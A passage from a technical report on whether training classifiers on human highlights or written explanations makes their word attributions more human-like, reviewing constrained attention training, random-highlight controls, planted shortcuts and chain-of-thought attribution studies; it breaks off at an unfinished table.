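A model guided by rollout therefore has to change its attention throughout the network to satisfy the penalty.

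The attention targets may be even easier to match because the researchers multiply the attention weights by 100 and apply a softmax before comparing them with the targets. Suppose that in a six-word sentence the two highlighted words have weights of 0.20 and the others 0.15. After rescaling, the highlighted words have 0.49 each and the others 0.003, so a lead of only 0.05 is enough to reduce the explanation loss from 0.20 to 0.004. The researchers did not rescale the other guided attributions this way, so attention and rollout differ in more than whether they cover a single layer or the whole network.

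### Forcing the match through the whole network

When joint training guided rollout, even rollout's AUC barely changed, at 28.7 compared with 27.9 without guidance. To test whether the network could match the highlights better, Ferreira and colleagues trained copies on the explanation loss alone, without labels. The AUC for rollout rose to 89.4, and the explanation loss fell to 0.032, half of the 0.064 reached in joint training. The model could match the highlights, but at the chosen λ the classification loss kept it from doing so. With larger values of λ, up to 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum, but the classification loss rose. This trade-off was steeper for rollout than for attention.

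The researchers then changed the training problem. Instead of adding the two losses with a fixed weight, they minimised the classification loss subject to an upper limit b on the explanation loss:

minimise L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b.

The researchers set b, the limit on the explanation loss, close to the lowest value a network could reach when trained on that loss alone. A program can approximate the solution by minimising L_cls + λ · (L_expl − b), raising λ while the explanation loss is above b and lowering it once the loss is below. The researchers kept a version of the model only if its explanation loss on held-out snippets was less than 1.1 times b, a test that none of the jointly trained models would have passed.

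| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Constrained, attention guided | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout guided | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, input-times-gradient guided | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

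When the stricter training guided attention, attention matched the human highlights even more closely, but the match for DecompX barely improved. When it guided rollout, the match improved greatly for every method. The DecompX score rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and the score for the version that includes the classifier rose from 58.5 to 76.9. Methods as different as DecompX and input-times-gradient are unlikely to show the same improvement by accident, so human highlights can change how a model weighs words, provided that the training constrains the whole network.

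A model can get a high score of this kind without being good at its task. The copies trained only on the explanation loss for rollout scored 83.3 with DecompX and 77.1 with the classifier included, about the same as the constrained copies. Rollout doesn't involve the classification head, so that head learned nothing from the training. Information from the highlighted words dominated these networks even though they had never learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

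The improvement was also smaller on other data. On the 50 business reviews, constrained rollout raised DecompX from 60.3 to 67.9, a gain of 7.6 points compared with 23.8 on the snippets. On the long film reviews, where DecompX needed too much memory, input-times-gradient rose only from 58.1 to 59.3. Some loss is normal on a new kind of text, but the highlights were also made differently. The same rule produced the training and test highlights for the snippets, so a model could raise its score by learning patterns specific to that rule. People made or corrected the highlights for the other reviews.

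### The effect on classification

The next table compares the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative labels. All columns except the first show results on out-of-domain data.

| Training | Snippets | Long film reviews | Business reviews | IMDB film reviews | Amazon film and TV reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
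| Joint, attention guided | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Constrained, attention guided | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
| Constrained, rollout guided | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Constrained, input-times-gradient guided | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

Constrained rollout, the training that brought every attribution method closer to the highlights, lowered F1 by 3.25 points on the snippets and by 1.45 to 2.45 points elsewhere. With fifteen copies per condition, all of these drops except the one on long film reviews are too large to attribute to chance. Input-times-gradient did even worse out of domain, and only about one in three of its training runs reduced both losses. The researchers kept training until they had fifteen runs that did, so its figures cover only successful runs.

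Joint training on attention improved the out-of-domain averages, as earlier studies had found. The gain on long film reviews was 2.09 points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors, and much of it came from fewer copies of the model doing very badly. A general shift towards the highlighted words probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the DecompX results barely changed. The constrained version's attention matched the highlights even better, but its average F1 on the out-of-domain data was slightly below the uninformed model's.

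Ferreira and colleagues also checked whether copies with higher alignment scores labelled new data better. They found no correlation, whether they measured alignment on the snippets or on the new data. A researcher who has trained several informed copies can't use the alignment score to pick the one that will generalise best.

Relying on the words people consider decisive can make a classifier worse, possibly because the other words carry useful information too. Kamp and colleagues measured this by showing models only the highlighted words and recording how much the probability of the correct label changed. Across their datasets, BERT generally became less confident in the correct label without the surrounding words, while ModernBERT tended to become more confident. They also found that highlights that suffice for a confident prediction do not necessarily improve a model when used in training.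 A classifier that relies almost entirely on the highlighted words may lose context it needs, and how much this matters probably depends on the model.

### Limits of the evidence

Ferreira and colleagues studied only sentiment classification, using one model of moderate size. They argue that other tasks are unlikely to behave differently because the problem lies in the method itself. The two-layer example partly supports this argument, since it does not depend on what the labels mean. The strength of an attention penalty's effect on the rest of a network may still vary. In the natural language inference experiment, the layer below the trained heads changed considerably. Kamp and colleagues trained four models with an attention penalty on six datasets and found that the effect on classification varied with the task and the model.

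A further limitation is that the highlights come from a rule that ignores whether a phrase supports the label. Training a model to match them could make it give more weight to "dull" in a positive review. Training on highlights that people chose for each label might reduce accuracy less, or transfer better to new texts.

Forcing a network to match any fixed selection of words could make classification harder. Ferreira and colleagues did not train constrained copies to match randomly selected words, so we also can't tell from their results how much of the lost accuracy is due to the words people highlighted and how much is due to the constraint itself.

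## Testing against models trained on random highlights

A model trained to match human highlights differs from an uninformed copy in two ways. Its training included an added loss, and that loss contained information about which words people consider important. Even if its content is meaningless, an added loss pulls the parameters away from the values that best fit the labels, which can keep a model from memorising its training texts.

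A third copy can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of its content. It trains with the same loss, but on randomly chosen words. If U, R and H are the scores of the uninformed, random-highlight and human-highlight models, then

H − U = (R − U) + (H − R).

The first difference on the right is the effect of adding a loss, and the second is the effect of what people marked. Without R, a reader could wrongly credit the highlights with the whole improvement. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained BERT's attention on human highlights in 600 film reviews, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5%. They compared this model with an uninformed one, so we don't know how much of the six-point gain came from the highlights. A similar control is possible with written explanations, and *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022)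 shuffled them among the training examples.

### An earlier case in visual question answering

The control first gave a surprising result in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Such models often rely on the question alone, for example by answering "yellow" whenever asked the colour of a banana. Two methods, HINT and SCR, penalise a model if its answer is not most sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant.

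Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested HINT and SCR on a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test questions. Accuracy on the test questions was 40.1% without either method. With human cues it rose to 48.2% for HINT and 49.1% for SCR, and with random cues to 48.1% and 49.1%. Inverted cues, which marked the regions people considered irrelevant, worked equally well. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. They concluded that the methods made models rely less on the answers common in training. A much simpler penalty, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, gave 48.9% accuracy on the test questions.

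The one advantage of the human cues was that HINT and SCR trained on them found relevant regions better than the other versions did. Even then, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

Later work showed that human explanations can outperform random ones. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined a penalty on importances with losses on the model's answers. One of these losses trains the model to answer correctly when it receives only the relevant regions. On questions whose answers were distributed differently from those in the training data, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with human cues and fell to 33.3% with random ones.

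Poor training data can also hide the value of human cues. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the model's input contained all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions. For the other questions, object-detection software had missed or misidentified relevant objects. With this input, aligning the model's attention with human cues slightly lowered accuracy. When they supplied the missing objects in training and tested only on questions with complete input, alignment raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.2% on questions whose answers were distributed differently from those in training.

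### The experiment with text classifiers

Herrewijnen and colleagues applied the random control to text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a newer transformer, on four datasets with human highlights: full-length film reviews, the sentiment treebank, HateXplain, and VAST. VAST contains newspaper comments for or against a topic such as home schooling. They trained on 100, 200, 500 or all available texts and averaged results over three random seeds.

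The researchers trained some models with no added loss, some with a loss that encouraged even attention across the text, and the rest to match either human highlights or the same number of randomly selected tokens. They guided the models' top-layer attention and tried five losses for matching it to the selected tokens. Squared error, absolute error and Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) measure the distance between the attention weights and their targets. Order loss penalises a model for giving a highlighted token less attention than an unhighlighted one. Attention-mass loss adds up the attention on unhighlighted tokens.

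Where possible, the researchers drew the random tokens only from those that people had left unmarked. If people had marked most of a text, the "random" highlight was all the unmarked tokens. This must have happened often in the treebank, where the human highlights were dense. Random highlights chosen this way should push attention away from the words people chose, so the difference H − R could overstate the value of human highlights compared with truly random ones.

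The researchers first scaled each added loss to the size of the classification loss, then searched for the learning rate and the loss weight λ that gave the best classification. This is sensible for building a classifier, but it can produce a λ too small to test whether attributions change. For BERT on the full treebank, the search gave λ = 0.15 for the squared-error loss.

Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP as the independent attribution method. They computed it for each model on 100 test texts, except for stance detection, whose test set has only 21. They used AUC to measure how well the SHAP values matched the human highlights, with 0.5 being chance. The values were signed and referred to the label the model predicted, so when a model mislabels a text, the words that support the wrong label rank highest. This may be one reason more accurate models tended to match the highlights better,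 and a small rise in this AUC can simply reflect better classification.

### Attention changed much more than SHAP

The table shows BERT's results after training on the full sentiment treebank. In cells with two numbers, the first is for human highlights and the second is for random ones.

| Added loss | Classification F1 | Attention AUC (guided) | SHAP AUC (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
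| Even attention | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Squared error | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Order | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| Attention mass | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.62 |

With the squared-error loss, human highlights raised the attention score from 0.49 to 0.77. The SHAP score was 0.64 without explanations, 0.60 with human highlights and 0.61 with random ones. The other losses gave the same pattern. The paper reports no standard deviations for the SHAP scores. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.2 across snippets, the average over 100 snippets has a standard error of 0.02. The drop from 0.64 to 0.60 could then be due to chance, but a rise as large as the one in attention would have been obvious.

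Classification improved slightly whether the highlights were human or random. On four sets of out-of-domain reviews, training with the squared-error loss raised F1 by one to three points with human highlights and by one to two points with random ones.

DeBERTa's results on HateXplain show best why the random control is necessary. After training on all the data, the uninformed model had a SHAP AUC of 0.57. With the attention-mass loss, the AUC was 0.75 with human highlights and 0.74 with random ones, so only 0.01 of the 0.18 rise came with the human content. Without the control, the whole rise would have looked like strong evidence that the model had learned to weigh words more as people do. Averaged over the five losses, the AUC was 0.72 with human highlights and 0.70 with random ones. It was higher with human highlights for every loss, by 0.01 to 0.03, so their content may have had a small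 effect.

Errors in the printed results weaken some of this evidence. For DeBERTa on the treebank, the SHAP scores with human and random highlights match to two decimal places in all 20 comparisons, although the attention scores differ. This looks like a copying mistake. The table for BERT on HateXplain repeats the treebank figures, so we can't tell from it whether BERT behaved like DeBERTa on hate speech.

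The other two datasets are weak tests for BERT. On the full set of film reviews, the uninformed model's attention AUC was 0.64, and training on human highlights moved it only to between 0.63 and 0.70, perhaps because the softmax targets spread importance too evenly over such long texts. Since the training barely changed the attention, SHAP was unlikely to show a change in word use. In stance detection, BERT's F1 was between 0.38 and 0.57 after training on all 519 comments, so it had learned little about the task in any condition.

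### Random highlights and overfitting

Random highlights could improve classification considerably when there were few training texts. With 500 film reviews, BERT's F1 was 0.74 without an added loss. It averaged 0.89 over the five losses with human highlights and 0.87 with random ones. Encouraging even attention gave 0.73.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the highlights hinder overfitting by adding noise to training. A large network can memorise a few hundred texts by picking up on accidental details, such as an actor's name that happens to occur only in positive reviews. A penalty with a different target for each text keeps changing the attention in ways unrelated to those details, which makes them harder to fit. This could also explain why the loss for even attention didn't help, because its target is the same for every text.

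To test the idea, the researchers shuffled the labels among the training texts. The texts then contained no information about their labels, so a model could reduce its classification loss only by memorising which label went with each text. A model that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Without an added loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The models trained with highlights did not converge during the run, and their loss curves were very similar for human and random highlights.

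The test shows that the penalty makes memorising harder regardless of what people marked, but not that less memorising caused the higher F1 scores on real labels. Part of those gains may instead come from unstable training of the uninformed models. With 500 film reviews, the uninformed F1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 over only three seeds, which suggests that at least one run went badly. The search had also selected the highest learning rate in its range for that model.

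The results were more extreme with 200 treebank snippets, where BERT scored 0.37 without an added loss, 0.87 with squared error and human highlights, and 0.86 with random ones. A classifier that gives every snippet the same label would score about 0.34, so BERT had learned almost nothing without the added loss. Any change that stabilised training, such as a lower learning rate, might have produced much of the same gain. A fair test of the overfitting explanation would compare random highlights with standard ways to limit overfitting, as Shrestha and colleagues did with their simple penalty for image questions.

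### A planted shortcut

Human highlights were clearly better than random ones in one experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews. In altered positive reviews, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark. In altered negative reviews, they replaced every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark. A model could then label the altered reviews from the punctuation alone.

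Each model was tested on three versions of the test reviews. In the first, positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks, as in training. In the second, the marks were swapped. The third kept the original punctuation.

The table shows BERT's results after training with 75% of the reviews altered. The order within cells is again human, then random.

| Added loss | F1 on clean text | Attention AUC | SHAP AUC |
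|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Even attention | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Squared error | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| Absolute error | 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.51 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.82 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.51 |
| Order | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Attention mass | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

On clean text, models trained with the squared-error loss reached an F1 of 0.83 with human highlights and 0.57 with random ones. Models trained without an added loss reached 0.55. The random highlights never included exclamation or question marks, so they also directed attention away from the shortcut, but that alone was not enough. The models apparently needed to learn which other words to use. The order loss was an exception, because it produced equally large gains with both kinds of highlight. The attention-mass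 loss helped little with either.

The paper lists a standard deviation of zero for all the clean-text scores, which is implausible for runs with different seeds, so the amount of chance variation is unknown. Still, models trained on human highlights clearly outperform those trained on random highlights with three of the five loss functions.

The highlights had helped BERT learn words it could use when the punctuation shortcut was absent, but the models still relied on the shortcut when it was present. When the punctuation was flipped, F1 was 0.00 for the uninformed model and only 0.01 for the model trained with squared error and human highlights, because almost every answer followed the punctuation and was wrong.

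This dependence was weaker when the shortcut was less common in training. With 25% of reviews altered, F1 on flipped punctuation was 0.07 without an added loss, 0.09 with random highlights and 0.27 with human ones. Raising λ also made the models trained with human highlights less vulnerable to flipped punctuation. DeBERTa was less vulnerable to the shortcut even without an added loss. With 75% of reviews altered, its F1 on clean text was 0.88, which left little for the highlights to improve.

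### Why the SHAP scores may have stayed the same

SHAP did not show the improvement on clean text. With the squared-error loss and 75% of reviews altered, SHAP's AUC was 0.54 without an added loss, 0.55 with human highlights and 0.52 with random ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that such results could mean either that training on highlights changed the model's decision process only slightly or that SHAP failed to detect the change.

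For the treebank, it is plausible that training had only a small effect on the model's decision process. F1 changed by only a few points, and human highlights had little advantage over random ones. Using several other independent attributions, Ferreira and colleagues also found little change on treebank snippets after ordinary joint training. Several methods could all miss the same change, but a small effect is the simpler explanation.

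The first reading fits the shortcut experiment less well. A model whose F1 on clean text is 0.83 must process that text differently from one that scores 0.55. But the researchers do not specify whether they ran SHAP on clean test reviews or on those with the shortcut. If the reviews had the shortcut, an unchanged alignment score could be correct, because both models followed the punctuation in them. If the reviews were clean, SHAP or the alignment score missed a real difference.

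An AUC based on human highlights would detect this change poorly even if SHAP were perfectly accurate. The average film review has 489 tokens, and people highlighted 33 of them. Suppose 25 of the 456 unhighlighted tokens are punctuation marks, and training moves all of them from the top of the importance ranking to the bottom. AUC compares pairs of highlighted and unhighlighted tokens, and punctuation marks appear in 25/456 of those pairs, so AUC rises by only 0.05 if no other tokens change places.

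SHAP also divides credit among words that can replace one another. If any one of the 25 marks is enough to raise the probability of the label from 0.5 to 1, the exact Shapley value of each mark is 0.5/25 = 0.02. A sentiment word with a value of 0.03 would rank above every mark, although the marks together contribute 0.5. The shortcut could therefore determine most of the model's answers without appearing at the top of the ranking.

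Other attribution methods can miss even a single-token shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted special tokens that determined the label and confirmed that BERT had learned to use them. They checked how often each method ranked the inserted token first. In film-review snippets, a method based on the size of the gradient did so 99% of the time and input-times-gradient 29%. Integrated gradients ranged from 29% to 81%, depending mainly on the baseline.

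Bastings and colleagues tested LIME, which masks words as SHAP does, but not SHAP itself. LIME's best configuration found 98% of the tokens when the label depended on a single token. When the label depended on two tokens together, the same configuration found only 59% of them in Wikipedia comments. Masking methods can therefore detect simple shortcuts, but a method that finds one kind of shortcut may miss another.

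*Feature salience* (2026) disputes the broader assumption that features with high attributions, including those from SHAP, are informative for the task. In a well-known example used to support this assumption, an attribution map for a classifier of car and horse photographs highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be associated with one of the two classes. One such success does not show that a method will find shortcuts reliably.

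The planted shortcut would allow a more direct test. A researcher could add up the SHAP values of all the punctuation marks and compare the totals for the uninformed, random-highlight and human-highlight models, separately for each version of the test reviews. If human highlights reduced reliance on punctuation, the total should be lower for the human-highlight models, particularly those with a higher λ that performed better on flipped punctuation. If their F1 on flipped punctuation improved but the total was no lower, the problem would probably be with SHAP.

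## Informing a model with written explanations, in training or in the prompt

Written explanations can affect a model's attributions only indirectly, whereas a penalty based on highlights acts on them directly. A model can learn to write explanations along with its labels, which changes its parameters, or it can read explanations in its prompt, which changes only its input. Researchers have often measured whether either approach improves classification, but rarely whether the model then weighs the words of a text more as people do.

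### Learning to write an explanation after the label

A model that learns to write a label followed by a human explanation usually minimises

L = −log p(y | x) − Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁),

where x is the text, y the correct label and eₜ the t-th token of the explanation. Suppose the text is "A dull plot but superb acting", the label is "positive" and the explanation is "The acting is superb". The first term falls when the model gives "positive" a higher probability, and the second when it predicts the words of the explanation better. Neither term contains an attribution, so any rise in the alignment score would be a side effect.

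The label may come to depend more on "acting" and "superb" if the network uses the same information for both outputs. But the network could predict "positive" because of "but" and then copy the two words into a suitable explanation, and both terms of the loss would still be low.

This training doesn't use an attribution method, so any method can serve as an independent attribution. But the researcher has to compute attributions for the label alone, because otherwise "acting" could get a high score just because the model had to copy it into the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, split the gradient-based importance of each input word into a part for the label and a part for the explanation.

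Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether labels and explanations depended on the same words in T5 models trained on human-written explanations. They removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of input tokens that mattered most for the label, retrained the model and measured how well its explanations helped another model find the correct answer. The explanations helped less than when random tokens were removed. Removing the tokens that mattered most for the explanation also hurt the labels more than removing random ones. Since the two outputs rely on some of the same words, training on explanations could also change which words the label depends on. But they did not test whether this training had moved the label's attributions towards the words people highlighted.

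### Reliance on shortcuts after training

*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* tested whether learning to write human explanations makes models rely less on shortcuts. The researchers trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on natural language inference and common-sense questions. One test used 333 "hard" sentence pairs containing words that suggest the wrong label, such as "sleeping", which suggests a contradiction, in a pair that is not one.

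The effect depended on the model and the amount of training data. With 1,000 training pairs, explanations raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 3.6 points for the medium-sized GPT-2 and by 1.4 points for the smaller version of BART. With 50,000 pairs, they lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for GPT-2 and 2.3 points for BART. The smaller T5 showed no clear gain with 1,000 pairs and lost about two to three points with more data. The 3.6-point gain amounts to only twelve of the 333 hard pairs, although the figures are averages over five seeds. Results on common-sense questions were even more mixed.

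The content of the explanations mattered. With 1,000 pairs, the larger BART gained 2.0 points on the hard pairs when each pair came with its own explanation, and lost 2.5 points when the researchers shuffled the explanations among the pairs. Random highlights, by contrast, had often helped classifiers about as much as human ones. The kind of human explanation also mattered on common-sense questions, where accuracy rose by 2.2 points with explanations of why the right answer was right and fell by 4.1 points with explanations of why the other answers were wrong. Cutting the second kind to the same maximum length as the first did not remove the difference.

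Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, found larger and more consistent gains. Despite the word "prompting" in the title, they trained the models to answer in the form "No it is contradiction because…". On the hardest part of ANLI, the accuracy of a T5 model with three billion parameters rose from 57.9% to 74.8%.

They argue that explanations make single words less useful as shortcuts, and give two pieces of evidence. The first is a test in which models received only the second sentence of each e-SNLI pair. A model trained on labels reached 63.7%, while one trained with explanations reached 33.1%, about the same as guessing. This fits their argument, but a model that gave every incomplete pair the same label would also score about 33%, so the low score does not show which words the model uses when it has both sentences.

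The second is a measure of how strongly an input word w is associated with a label l:

PPMI(w, l) = max( log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ], 0 ).

This measure of association is zero if the word and the label occur together no more often than chance would predict. For "frowning" and "contradiction", it was about 0.1 with labels alone and about 0 with explanations. Kavumba and colleagues computed these figures from the training data, not from a trained model, so the drop is not evidence that the model gave "frowning" less weight. It presumably comes from counting associations over longer outputs, since adding an explanation to a pair changes neither its words nor its label.

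Their results on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts based on shared words, are also too mixed to support a general conclusion. On one type of pair, explanations raised the accuracy of T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, from 24.3% to 53.9%, but lowered the large T5's accuracy from 38.6% to 17.1%. The same training may have weakened one kind of shortcut and strengthened another.

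### Explanations written by models, and random words

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, using six datasets. Training with explanations led to a lower test loss than training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. The loss covered only the ratings, not the explanations.

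Language models, not people, wrote these explanations. Three models, each given four prompts, together produced twelve ratings and twelve explanations per conversation. The researchers averaged the ratings and had one of the models merge the explanations. The result shows that explanations like these can be useful in training, but not that the model learned to judge conversations for the same reasons people do.

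Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words. Dictionary words gave little or no benefit, but words drawn at random from the real explanations helped, even though they no longer formed sentences or described the conversation in question. The table shows the mean squared error for naturalness on 500 conversations that human experts had rated.

| Training text | Mean squared error |
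|---|---|
| Rating only | 0.0175 |
| Rating and random words from the explanations | 0.0141 |
| Rating and real explanation | 0.0117 |

The random words in the middle row, drawn in proportion to how often they occurred in the explanations, produced 59% of the improvement that the real explanations did. On the six other test sets, they produced between 20% and 40% of it. These words still contained some information about the task, since the explanations often used terms such as those in the rating guidelines. Shah and colleagues suggest that the words also acted as noise that made overfitting harder. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, but models trained with explanations did not.

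In Kavumba and colleagues' experiments, replacing the explanations with random words reduced accuracy on e-SNLI to 0%, compared with 91.6% with the original explanations and 88.4% with labels alone. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model trained on random words had probably stopped writing usable labels. Because its training failed, it is a poor control for the content of the explanations.

Shah and colleagues compared the parameters of models trained with and without explanations. The largest differences were usually in the attention mechanism's query weights, which help determine how much each token draws on the others. They interpret this as a change in how the model attends to relevant tokens. But the comparison measures only how much the parameters differ, so attention could have shifted towards the words people consider important or away from them. They did not compute attributions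 for the input words.

The words people mark as important are not always the most useful ones to train on. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) trained small models to write reasoning along with their answers, then replaced the reasoning with a few important words. Words marked by annotators improved performance somewhat, but words selected by integrated gradients improved it more. Training on explanations can therefore improve a model's performance for reasons that have little to do with what people judge important.

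### Making the answer and its explanation depend on the same words

If a model often chooses a label for one reason and writes an explanation based on other words, training could try to bring the two together. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, did this with two Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. The model first answered a multiple-choice question and then wrote five different explanations of its answer. The researchers computed how much each word of the question influenced the answer, and how much it influenced each explanation. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

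ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / [ m · (m² − 1) ],

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. They then used direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred text was the explanation with the highest correlation, and the rejected text was the one with the lowest.

On common-sense questions, with LIME as the attribution method, the larger model's average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and accuracy hardly changed. Training the model only to write the best explanations, without the rejected ones for comparison, lowered the correlation to 0.107, so good examples alone are apparently not enough to teach a model which words should influence it.

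The gains mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues checked them with a different attribution method. Models trained with LIME improved little when measured with integrated gradients, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the methods capture different kinds of importance. They consider it unlikely that the models had merely exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity, a second similarity measure, also improved. But both measures used attributions from the same method, so a change specific to that method could have improved both.

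A model can get a perfect score and still disagree with people about which words matter. When Model B in the report's first example labels "A dull plot but superb acting" positive, it relies mostly on "but" and "plot", which nobody highlighted. If each word matters exactly as much to the model's explanation as to its label, ρ is 1, but the AUC against the human highlights is only 0.25.

The opposite can also happen. A model may choose the label because of "superb" and "acting", then base its explanation on "plot". Its label attributions would match the highlights well, but ρ would be low. Admoni and colleagues asked annotators to judge only whether explanations read naturally and seemed plausible. The average ratings were 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 afterwards.

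### Explanations in the prompt

The explanations attached to the worked examples in a prompt may show a model which kinds of words matter, and the model can apply this to the new text. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) altered such explanations on three controlled tasks. Both the solution steps and the ordinary language around them contributed to performance, so the models used more than the format of the examples.

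Worked examples in the prompt make attributions harder to compare, because they account for some of the influence on the label. In the invented figures below, the raw columns show each word's share of the whole prompt's influence. The rescaled columns show each word's share of the total for the new text's words only.

| Part of the prompt | Raw, labels only | Raw, with explanations | Rescaled, labels only | Rescaled, with explanations |
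|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dull | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| plot | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| but | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| superb | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| acting | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | – |

After rescaling, the total for "superb" and "acting" rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The raw total falls from 0.32 to 0.22, which makes the model look less human-like, because every word of the text lost influence to the rest of the prompt. The highlighted words lost less than most of the others. AUC and Pearson correlation do not change when all scores are divided by the same number, so they need no rescaling as long as the rest of the prompt is left out. In this example, AUC rises from 0.69 to 0.94.

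Rescaling hides how much the model used the text. In the example, the text's share of the total influence fell from 0.80 to 0.40. If it had fallen to 0.01, the rescaled figures would describe differences too small to matter for the label. A researcher should therefore report the change in the text's share next to the alignment score.

When the model writes its own explanation before the label, as in chain-of-thought prompting, a word can also influence the label indirectly, through the explanation. Suppose that 0.30 of the 0.60 for "everything else" belongs to the model's explanation, and that "superb" accounts for half of the influence on that explanation. The indirect influence of "superb" is then 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is slightly more than its direct influence of 0.14 and which the direct attributions do not include. A researcher can trace the influence through the explanation in this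 way, or ask for the label first.

### What step-by-step examples did to word importances

In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) came close to directly testing whether explanations in a prompt make a model weigh words more as people do. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, eight worked examples, with or without a short written explanation before each answer. They used 50 questions from each of four datasets: film-review snippets, coin-flip puzzles, school mathematics and common-sense questions. They marked the words in each question that a person would consider relevant, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem, and used four gradient-based methods to measure how much those words influenced the final answer.

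The scores of the relevant words fell when the prompt included explanations, although Wu and colleagues had expected them to rise. This happened on all four datasets and with all four methods, even on the film-review snippets, where accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the scores were diluted, because the prompt with explanations was longer and the model also wrote an explanation before answering.

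This result can't settle whether the model became more human-like, as the table above shows. Wu and colleagues reported the average size of the relevant words' scores, not how those scores compared with the scores of the other words in the question. If the irrelevant words' scores fell even further, the model's ranking would have moved towards human judgement. The researchers also marked the relevant words themselves, and had no fixed rules for doing so in film reviews and common-sense questions.

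The scores of the relevant words also varied less when the researchers reworded the questions and when the model answered the same question 20 times with some randomness. The lower scores may explain part of this. If a word's score varies between 0.2 and 0.4, halving every score narrows the range to 0.1 to 0.2, although the word's relative importance varies just as much. Dividing the variation by the average score would separate any gain in stability from the drop in scores.

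These models are small and old by current standards, and explanations in the prompt did not generally improve their accuracy. Explanations might change word importances more in a newer model that makes better use of them.

### Citing the right features without using them

A clinical study shows that a model's own list of the words it used is a poor substitute for calculated attributions, though it would take much less computation to obtain. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 300 patients and name the five features, such as laboratory results and diagnoses, that mattered most to its prediction.

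In some conditions, the prompt included the five features that had most influenced the prediction of a second model, XGBoost, for the same patient. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and the researchers used SHAP to compute each feature's influence. They measured the overlap between the two lists as the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Prompt | Overlap of cited features | Accuracy |
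|---|---|---|
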